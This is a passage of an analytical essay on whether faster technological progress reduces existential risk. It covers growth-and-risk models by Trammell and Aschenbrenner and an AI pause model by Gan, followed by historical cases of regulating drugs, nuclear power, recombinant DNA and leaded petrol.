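Wealth also helps with dangers nobody foresaw, because it pays for knowledge, energy, communications and organisations. In an encyclopedia article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky point out that people in rich countries live much longer than people in poor ones. The American death rate from pneumonia and influenza fell by 88 percent during the twentieth century. They also cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard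 from his workplace.

These figures don't show that less regulation would have made people even safer. Short thinks government monitoring of public health helped lower death rates, and that this monitoring might not have happened under the policies Wildavsky preferred. Wildavsky also inferred from rising life expectancy that new technologies bring more safety than danger. Even if that is true of new technologies overall, a particular one could still bring more danger than safety.

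Wildavsky's argument also has a fairness problem. He held that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks, just as an economy adapts because some firms fail. But when the parts are people, some suffer from other people's experiments. Short complains that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms but pays little attention to who gets which. Waldron makes the same objection to balancing liberty against security.

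The most important limit is that people must survive their errors to learn from them. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses". In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, a 1978 article, he and Sanford Weiner accepted that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the dangers they couldn't recover from. They also warned that people can always imagine more nightmares, so a society could use up its resources preparing for disasters that never happen.

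This leaves a gap in his theory. According to Short, *Searching for Safety* favours anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Both conditions may fail for an engineered pathogen that could kill everyone, but resilience is useless if nobody is left to recover. So anyone who argues that progress protects people from extinction can't assume that people will learn from the disaster.

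### Spending less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster progress makes it more likely that an existential catastrophe will *ever* happen. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance of survival is

*S* = e^(−*X*),

where *X* is cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard rates over all years. If the hazard rate is 0.5 percent for 100 years and zero afterwards, *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 percent.

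Their main step is to add up the risk by technology level instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there. If δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at technology level *A*, and *v*(*A*) is the speed at which technology advances through that level, then

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*.

Greater speed reduces each level's contribution, and it doesn't change which levels the world has to pass through.

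Suppose the world spends 20 years at a level of technology where few people can engineer a deadly pathogen, 50 years at a level where many can, and 30 years at a level where vaccines are catching up, after which it is safe. If the yearly hazard rates are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 percent, the three levels add 0.04, 0.40 and 0.06 to the cumulative hazard. The total is 0.5, which gives a 61 percent chance of survival. Getting through the middle level in 25 years instead of 50 would cut the total to 0.3 and raise the chance of survival to 74 percent.

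Faster progress can reduce cumulative risk and still look like a mistake at the time. If the world gets through the first level in 10 years instead of 20, cumulative risk falls from 0.50 to 0.48, because the world spends less time at the first level and would have passed through the middle level anyway. But the yearly hazard rate quadruples a decade earlier.

The table compares stagnation with several ways of crossing a dangerous period that ends in complete safety.

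| Path | Years of danger | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation, first 500 years | 500 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 37% |
| Normal speed | 100 | 0.5% | 0.50 | 61% |
| Double speed, same hazard rate | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| Double speed, hazard rate doubles | 50 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 61% |
| Double speed, hazard rate triples | 50 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 47% |

Stagnation is the only path on which the danger never ends, so the chance of survival falls to 14 percent after 1,000 years and tends to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if they did so often enough, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

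Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely. If the technology does become safe enough, they argue, people should want to reach that point sooner.

This reasoning doesn't account for when a catastrophe happens. In the table, stagnation gives a better chance of survival than normal speed for the first 250 years, so someone who cares mainly about her children and grandchildren could reasonably choose stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if catastrophe is certain eventually, faster progress can bring it much closer. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced to a permanent rate of 1 percent a year would last about 100.

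### Why richer societies might become safer

The simple model doesn't explain why the danger should ever end. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, it can end because people buy more safety as they get richer, since extra consumption becomes less valuable to them and they have more to lose by dying. Economists have made a similar argument about pollution, which may rise as a country industrialises and fall once its people can afford clean air. They call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

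In the second model, technology level *A* is also the most that people could consume, and they choose to consume a fraction *x* of it. They give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If people are consuming all they can and technology doubles, the hazard rate doubles if they go on consuming all they can. If they instead keep consumption where it was, *x* falls from 1 to ½, and the hazard rate becomes 2 × ¼, half of what it was. People can therefore become safer without consuming less, as long as β is greater than α.

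Whether people choose enough safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe eventually happens even under the policy people consider best. If γ is above 1, as most economists think, the risk of catastrophe at any given time eventually falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely.

The simulation sets γ at 1.5 and today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls. The chance of surviving from now on is 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead would add only 0.7 percentage points.

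A slowdown would also do little harm. At today's hazard rate, stopping all progress for ten years would add 0.01 to a cumulative risk of about 0.43. People would offset that increase if they used the time to cut the risk from later progress by 2 or 3 percent. That might be difficult if safety research had to stop too, but much easier if only one dangerous technology were paused.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) agrees that societies tend to care more about safety as they grow richer, and finds that models that assume this seem to fit the data. But it takes this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. Both conclusions can be right, since faster growth may lead people to pay for safety sooner, and people who are already rich may have good reason to start paying now.

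### When new steps are the danger

The danger discussed so far comes from having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since they could destroy civilization in any year they exist. Transition risk comes from developing something new, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. An experiment that might destroy the world is dangerous when someone first performs it, however long people wait beforehand.

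If each step carries a fixed risk, as in some of Jones's models, speed doesn't change the total risk. Ten steps are as dangerous over a decade as over a century. Only taking fewer steps reduces the total, so if all risk is transition risk, the safest policy is to stop altogether.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe these cases by making the hazard rate proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. When ζ is 0, only state risk exists, and doubling the speed halves the total risk. When ζ is 1, doubling the speed also doubles the yearly hazard rate, so the total risk stays the same. When ζ is above 1, moving faster makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because researchers have less time to learn from one step before taking the next. The last row of the table corresponds to a ζ of about 1.6.

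If people respond to the extra danger by spending more on safety, faster progress can reduce the total risk even when ζ is well above 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of testing sewage for new viruses, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

The December 2025 version of the paper combines the two kinds of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival, so there is no trade-off between them.

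To see what this depends on, suppose the yearly hazard rate in the dangerous century is again 0.5 percent at normal speed. In one world, state risk makes up 0.4 percentage points of that and transition risk 0.1, while in the other the shares are reversed. In both, doubling the speed halves the time in danger and quadruples the yearly transition risk.

| Speed of progress | Survival if most risk is state risk | Survival if most risk is transition risk |
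|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 20% | 61% |
| Half of normal | 43% | 67% |
| Normal | 61% | 61% |
| Double | 67% | 43% |
| Four times normal | 61% | 20% |

The safest speed is double the normal speed in the first world and half of it in the second, even though both worlds are equally dangerous today. Complete stagnation is eventually fatal in both. So even if the safest growth rate is always above zero, we can't tell whether to speed up or slow down without knowing where the danger comes from.

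Trying to outrun risk is good advice in the first world but very bad advice in the second. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) misses this difference when it concludes from the paper that risk is "not eliminated by waiting" but "outrun".

### If safety work keeps its own pace

Speeding up all technology equally would bring protective inventions forward along with dangerous ones. But in an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, danger grows with technology while safety depends on something with its own timetable, such as treaties or careful laboratory habits. Technology at time *t* is *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*, and a safety factor *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2) lowers the hazard rate over time. The hazard rate is *A* × *x* = (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2), so cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below 1 and infinite if *k* is 1 or more.

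To get more realistic numbers, we can measure time in centuries and divide the hazard rate by ten, so that it starts at about 0.1 percent a year. The chance of survival is then 82 percent if *k* is 0.5, 61 percent if *k* is 0.8 and 37 percent if *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, faster technology makes catastrophe certain, although we would probably have survived with slower technology.

The example is as artificial as the models it is meant to counter, but its assumption is plausible. A company can double its research budget in a year, while governments may take decades to negotiate the creation of an international inspection agency. Progress is more likely to make people safer if the institutions that manage its dangers can speed up too.

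### Doubts about a "time of perils"

The argument for speed also works only if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a temporary period of danger a "time of perils", after which a civilization that has learned to manage its technology is fairly safe. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that we are living through one. If powerful new technologies have made the risk high today, even more powerful ones might raise it further.

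Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting the danger to pass. The first is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting politically. But China and India each have over 15 percent of the world's population, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either country's government already does, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a far larger factor than that. The second is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but a pathogen or an AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars as well.

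The third is the Kuznets curve, which he considers one of the best arguments available. He objected that in Aschenbrenner's first model, from 2020, the danger came from consumption, whereas the risk of bioterrorism depends more on what people know how to make. The 2024 model largely meets this objection, because its hazard rate rises with technology.

His other objection is harder to answer. The Kuznets curve depends on governments choosing the best available policy, but safety from extinction benefits every country, so each would rather let the others pay for it. Politicians also have little reason to spend money on dangers that may not appear until long after the next election. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

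Even if policy is as good as their model assumes, the danger may last a long time. With the numbers in their simulation, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. Thorstad shows why duration matters. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, people have a 64 percent chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten.

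If Thorstad is right that the danger may not pass, one of the main reasons for hurrying disappears. That alone doesn't justify an end to invention, since stagnation would eventually be fatal too. People would be choosing how long civilization lasts, and slower progress would make it last longer only if the technologies they postponed were more dangerous than the ones they already had.

### Restricting one technology

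Hardly any government proposes to halt all progress. Most controls apply to a single technology or to some of its uses. In the models, a control reduces cumulative risk if it lowers the hazard rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period.

Suppose a rule on DNA synthesizers slows all technological progress by 1 percent, so that the dangerous century lasts about 101 years. The rule improves the chance of survival if it lowers the average hazard rate from 0.5 percent to below about 0.495 percent. That is a small reduction for a rule that makes engineered pandemics noticeably less likely. A control that doubled the length of the dangerous period would have to cut the hazard rate by more than half.

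A rule can also restrict what people build without restricting what they learn. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on Aschenbrenner's first model, suggests that a civilisation could safely know how to make nuclear weapons if it never made any. This is less reassuring when one person can use the knowledge to make a weapon at home.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. They recommend well-targeted measures that do little damage to progress in general. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, nevertheless cites their paper, along with Wildavsky, and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". That could be true if AI would speed up most other research, including research on safety, because restricting AI would then slow progress in general. But this conclusion needs a separate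 argument about AI, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model doesn't provide.

A model by the economist Li Gan gives mixed results. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), he models a company whose AI advances in 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a figure he takes from a forecasting group's example. One rule reserves minimum shares of the company's computing power for customers and safety research, which extends the 18 months to 30.

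If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. In ten versions of the model in which safety research works, similar rules lower that chance by 15 to 71 points. Gan describes the inputs as judgments, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But their direction depends on whether safety research works, so someone who wants to slow AI down needs a reason to think that researchers will use the extra time well.

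The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points even if safety research achieved nothing. The company's computing power would keep growing during the pause, so it would later pass through the most dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that began after about the thirteenth month would raise the risk, because a more dangerous system would be in use during the pause. The benefit of an early pause could disappear if the faster progress afterwards made each step more dangerous.

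### Growth and freedom

All these models concern the speed of technology and none measures freedom, so they are an argument for freedom only where control slows growth. If a licensing office takes three years to approve harmless vaccine research, researchers lose freedom and everyone else waits longer for protection. Approving it sooner would improve both safety and freedom.

Other controls may not slow growth at all. A government could put a camera in every home and still have excellent laboratories, so the argument for speed gives no reason to object to the cameras. Some restrictions could even speed up progress, such as forcing scientists to work on government projects, seizing land for laboratories, or testing drugs on prisoners without their consent. If these measures brought a safe future closer, that would count in their favour under the models.

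The safe future that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe may not be very free. In their second model, people become safer by giving up a growing share of what they could consume, partly through bans. They write that progress reduces risk partly because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". Consumption still grows in their simulation, but people may need permission for many more things.

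Wildavsky's argument is closer to a defence of freedom, because trial and error works best when many people can try different things without asking a central authority. But he values this freedom for what society learns from people's mistakes, and his argument applies only when everyone else can survive them. It would not justify letting a virologist work on a highly lethal and contagious pathogen at home.

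## What has strict control of technologies cost and saved?

Governments have restricted medicines, nuclear power, genetic engineering and leaded petrol for long enough that researchers can try to estimate the effects from what happened, rather than from models of growth and risk that use numbers nobody knows well. Each study still has to approximate what would have happened without the restriction.

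### Medicines

Thalidomide was a sedative that European doctors prescribed from the late 1950s. It caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In the United States, a 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked thalidomide because she thought the tests were inadequate.

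Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how thalidomide reached some Americans even though it was unapproved. Doctors could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. About 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets and gave the drug to some 20,000 patients, and ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

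Congress tightened the drug law in 1962. Companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing it on people. The FDA no longer had a fixed deadline for its decision. Test subjects had to give consent, which made patients freer in this respect.

The new law probably would not have stopped thalidomide. Kelsey had kept the drug off the market under the old law, and an article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believed thalidomide could have won approval even under the 1962 rules. But closer supervision of experimental drugs would probably have kept it from many of the 20,000 patients.

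The law also seems to have greatly reduced the number of new drugs. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. The American average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

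Peltzman concluded that patients had lost many good drugs and saved little on bad ones, for a net loss of $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions would have cost them. He reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on bad drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug would have fallen as they learned from experience. But demand hardly changed during a new drug's first four years.

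*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, objects that Peltzman's equation includes only causes that affect the demand for drugs, and that he then blames the law for everything the equation can't explain. But chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries, and companies might have adopted more expensive safety tests anyway. The thalidomide disaster could also have made doctors and companies wary of new drugs. The paper cites the economist Stanley Lebergott, who thought the disaster would have had this effect even if the FDA had done nothing.

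British drug companies worked with the same science as American ones and had heard about the same disaster, but had a different regulator, so comparing the two countries helps show the law's effect. By Peltzman's figures, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71. This suggests that the law prevented or delayed many drugs, though probably not all 25 a year that Peltzman attributed to it.

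Peltzman's test of whether drugs worked is weaker. Many illnesses improve without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years and think it is helping. The FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962 and found roughly three in ten ineffective. Many of these products were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out of his estimate, but the finding still makes doctors' experience harder to trust as he did. The 1973 article also leaves out drug safety, the public's main concern in 1962.

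At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman replied that he wasn't a pharmacologist and that his estimate didn't require a list, but he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later. The American delay, which had looked like a pure loss in 1973, had protected some Americans from these injuries, though one example can't refute an estimate about hundreds of drugs.

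### Faster reviews and different standards

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues, which found that approvals piled up in the two months before each deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were three times as likely as others to leave the market later, and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. The researchers checked whether these drugs had been riskier to begin with and found no sign of it.

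This is stronger evidence against hurrying to meet a deadline than against fast approval, because the drugs that did better included some that the FDA had approved earlier in the cycle. Speed can also save many lives. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study of the same trade-off, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

Regulators must choose how much proof to demand as well as how quickly to decide. They can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. By convention, a trial should give a useless drug no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the limit that would minimize expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. They used American data on each disease's burden to estimate how bad each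 kind of mistake would be. The table also includes two figures from an earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*.

| Disease | Best chance of passing for a useless drug | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% | Isakov and colleagues |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | Montazerhodjat and Lo |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 8.1% | Montazerhodjat and Lo |
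| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% | Isakov and colleagues |

To see why the threshold varies so much, suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones. A typical trial with the 2.5 percent threshold passes two or three of the useless drugs and rejects 20 of the good ones. If the regulator raises the threshold to 25 percent without changing the size of the trial, it passes 25 useless drugs and rejects only about two good ones. Patients get roughly 18 more good drugs and 22 more useless ones. The looser standard is much better if missing a good drug is ten times as bad as taking a useless one, as it might be for someone with a few months to live, but the stricter standard is better if missing a good drug is only half as bad.

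These calculations assume that companies would go on testing the same mix of drugs. A looser standard might encourage them to submit more useless ones, in which case the best threshold would be stricter. But the general result is convincing. A uniform standard restricts the freedom of dying patients most, although they have the least to lose. Loosening it for pancreatic cancer would give those patients more choice and probably save lives as well.

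The FDA published draft guidance in January 2026 on Bayesian trials, which can use earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first design method the guidance proposes still calibrates a trial to the rate at which useless drugs pass.

### Nuclear power

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to work out which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal-fired plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

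"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution as fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. The paper argues that the phase-out would have been worthwhile only if the risk or cost of a nuclear accident were far greater than the evidence suggests.

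An earlier version of the study put the cost at $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes that version's figure of 1,100 extra deaths annually. The gap between the two versions is a reason not to rely on any exact figure. The deaths are also estimates based on what scientists know about pollution, not a count of people killed by coal smoke. But Jarvis and colleagues noted that even the largest estimates of what Germany saved on accidents and waste were far below the $12 billion. If they are right, the phase-out left both power companies less free and the public less safe, instead of trading freedom for safety. The result might not hold for a country that could replace its reactors with wind or solar power.

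Japan stopped all its reactors after the Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less energy in response, and that more died in very cold weather as a result. The government was also urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not explain the whole drop in energy use.

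*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists' first version of the study, concluded that more expensive electricity had killed more people than the accident. A summary by Neidell and colleagues puts the accident's toll at a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. They think deaths from higher prices would exceed that total in four years if their results apply to the whole country. The abstract of the 2021 version omits this comparison.

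A better comparison is between the deaths from cold and the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown prevented, since shutting the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. If the four-year figure is correct, the shutdown had to prevent about one accident like Fukushima every four years, or a rarer but much worse one, to save lives overall. That seems unlikely, although a count of deaths omits the people who lost their homes. Evacuation, also a safety measure, caused most of the accident's own deaths. Some evacuation was surely necessary, but moving frail people out of hospitals can be more dangerous than a small dose of radiation.

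### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to pause. The pause covered only the most dangerous experiments, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it.

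The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met with lawyers and others at Asilomar in California and agreed on principles for resuming the work. The principles matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, with secure laboratories for the riskier work and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned many of these principles into rules in June 1976.

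Some people wanted much more control. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day the rules appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The city eventually let the research continue under local safety rules. Meanwhile, the national rules became looser as scientists gained experience and the feared dangers didn't appear. The memoir of Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health at the time, dates their revision to 1976–78 and the "winding down" to 1979–81.

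Nobody has a good estimate of this episode's drawbacks or benefits, because there was no comparable country where biologists carried on without precautions. The drawbacks were probably small, since American patients could buy insulin from genetically engineered bacteria by 1982, only eight years after Berg's letter. The safety benefit may have been small too, since the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people feared. But nobody knew that in 1974, and the rules did not become permanent.

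That was partly because the people who wrote the rules also had to follow them, which gave them a strong reason to remove any that no longer seemed necessary. The same conflict of interest could have led them to loosen the rules too soon. The moratorium was also unusually easy to enforce because few people could do the experiments, most of them knew each other, and many depended on the same source of funding.

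### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, but a government committee found no good reason to ban it. The Environmental Protection Agency began to phase it out only in 1975. Tradeoffs' *What NASCAR Can Teach Us About Pollution and Social Determinants of Health* (2021) notes that most consumers could still buy leaded petrol until 1996.

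McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the harm to people still alive. They combined surveys of lead in people's blood with records of petrol use, and concluded that more than 170 million Americans had high levels as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 points per person according to HealthDay's *Many U.S. Adults Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022).

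These totals are less certain than they look because the researchers had to infer older people's exposure from petrol sales and took the effect of lead on IQ from other studies. Paint and water pipes also exposed children to lead, so petrol did not cause all of the loss.

Car racing provides cleaner evidence. NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, was exempt from the ban and used leaded fuel until 2007. Each race released more than 10 kilograms of lead. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) compared counties with and without racetracks, before and after NASCAR switched. According to the American Economic Association's summary, death rates in the two groups were nearly identical before 2007. Afterwards they fell significantly further in the racing counties, and by a smaller amount in neighbouring ones.

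Hollingsworth and Rudik estimate that each gram of lead in petrol does more than $1,100 of damage through deaths among elderly people alone, and that the switch to unleaded petrol at racetracks saved $2.2 billion a year. The dollar figures depend on the value they give to a life, and results from racetracks may not apply to ordinary roads. But it is hard to think of another reason for deaths near racetracks to fall at just that time.

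Removing lead from petrol took very little freedom from drivers, who could still drive wherever they liked. Children had no say in whether they breathed the fumes. Even the weak version of the precautionary principle would have supported a ban in the 1920s, when people already knew that lead was poisonous. MDedge reports that McFarland found his own results "infuriating" for this reason.

### Regulation and invention in France

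Peltzman's study compared the years before and after 1962, so anything else that changed in 1962 could distort the result. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) largely avoids this problem by using a threshold in French law, which applies much stricter labour rules to companies with 50 or more employees. A company with 48 employees may therefore decide not to develop a better product, because making it would mean hiring enough people to reach 50.

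Aghion and colleagues looked at patents from more than 150,000 companies between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank. They found that companies just below the line were less likely to innovate, and that growing demand for their products encouraged less innovation. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.4 percent and harm people as much as a 2.2 percent cut in their consumption would.

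The evidence about companies near the line is strong, but the national figures also depend on the model. Because these are labour rules, we can't use the 5.4 percent figure to estimate the effect of licensing DNA synthesizers. The researchers also found that the rules discouraged small improvements but not radical inventions, whereas a licensing office can block radical inventions completely.

Well-run regulation can also help inventors. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, examine a 2015 Chinese reform that aimed to clear a backlog of drug applications and speed up approval. They present it as a case of better regulation promoting innovation.

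### Harms that people can see

Doctors can often identify the victim and the cause when a drug hurts someone, but nobody can say which patients died because a delay kept a good drug off the market. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too strict. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year and kill 100. If an official gets the blame for all 100 deaths but credit for saving only 50 people, approving the drug will look like a mistake to her, although it would save 900 lives a year on balance.

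Seidman gives evidence of this bias from the 1970s. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had criticised drug approvals at so many hearings that his staff hadn't tried to count them. He couldn't find any hearing about a failure to approve a drug. Between 1968 and 1972 the FDA approved no new drugs for the heart and circulation, and its staff blamed one very suspicious official who had the power to block them. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* adds that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while Britain continued to get them.

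Other pressures can make officials too lenient. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told Congress that drug companies put about a thousand times as much pressure on the FDA as consumer groups did. Patients waiting for a drug can also protest publicly. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments, and the agency announced faster procedures for life-threatening diseases the same month.

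The bias towards visible harms can lead to too little control as well as too much. A nuclear accident is on television for weeks, while deaths from coal smoke look like ordinary heart and lung disease, so Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants. The victims of leaded petrol were also invisible. No parent could know that their child would have scored three points higher on an IQ test without the fumes, and the government did too little for fifty years. We should therefore expect too much control where a technology's victims are easy to identify and the people harmed by controlling it are not, and too little where the reverse is true.

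Studies like these can partly correct the bias by estimating the number of hidden victims. But such estimates are less reliable than a list of names, and people with a stake in the result can pick the assumptions that suit them.

### If the first failure could be the last

In all four histories, society survived its mistakes and could change course. Doctors stopped prescribing thalidomide, and refiners took the lead out of petrol. Wildavsky's trial and error worked, though people suffered greatly from the errors. The researchers also relied on society surviving and changing course, because they compared death rates or inventions before and after a change, or between places. Nobody could do such a study of a technology that killed everyone. The absence of such a catastrophe from history is also weak evidence that one is unlikely, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

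The reasoning behind Isakov and colleagues' thresholds still applies, but it can lead a regulator to reject most safe technologies. Suppose a regulator judges new technologies, half of which are safe, using a trial as informative as the typical drug trial. If approving a dangerous technology is a thousand times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the best threshold gives a dangerous technology only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of passing, but it also rejects about six out of every seven safe technologies. In medicine, regulators can make both mistakes less common by requiring a larger trial, but a realistic trial of a technology that could kill everyone might itself cause the disaster.

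Recombinant DNA is the most useful of the four cases because scientists acted before anyone was hurt. Containment then let them learn about the danger from experiments that were unlikely to harm anyone outside the laboratory. A similar approach could work for other technologies if their dangers show up in small, contained tests and few people can skip those tests. It would fail for a pathogen that anyone could make at home, or for a system that seemed harmless until it was widely used.

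The histories of medicines and nuclear power suggest how officials would behave when deciding how much risk of extinction to accept, but they give little guidance on how much is acceptable. A regulator who wrongly blocked a safe technology might deprive millions of people of a cure without anyone noticing. One who approved a dangerous technology might also escape blame for years if, as with lead, the harm built up slowly and had no obvious victims.

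## Can a society gain safety without losing freedom?

A country inside its frontier can remove waste to become safer without losing freedom. Once it reaches the frontier, it can become safer without losing freedom only if someone moves the frontier outward, usually by inventing something.

Suppose a virologist buys DNA from five suppliers, and each makes her prove her identity separately. If they all accepted one certificate from her university, and the university checked just as carefully, she would fill in one form instead of five and attackers would find it no easier to buy DNA. The duplication persists because each supplier fears being blamed if it relies on someone else's check and that check is wrong.

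Cleaner indoor air lets a society gain safety while giving up less freedom. Suppose each person who catches a new virus infects three others. The outbreak shrinks only if people prevent more than two thirds of those infections, and a government might order everyone to stay home to do so. Suppose instead that filters in schools, offices and trains stop half of all infections, so that each case leads to 1.5 others. If 60 percent of people then choose to wear masks, and this cuts the infections they cause by 70 percent, each case leads to only 0.87 others and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the same mask-wearing would reduce the number only to 1.74, and the outbreak would grow. Landlords lose a little freedom if the law makes them install filters, but far less than everyone would lose in a lockdown.

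### Who supplies safety?

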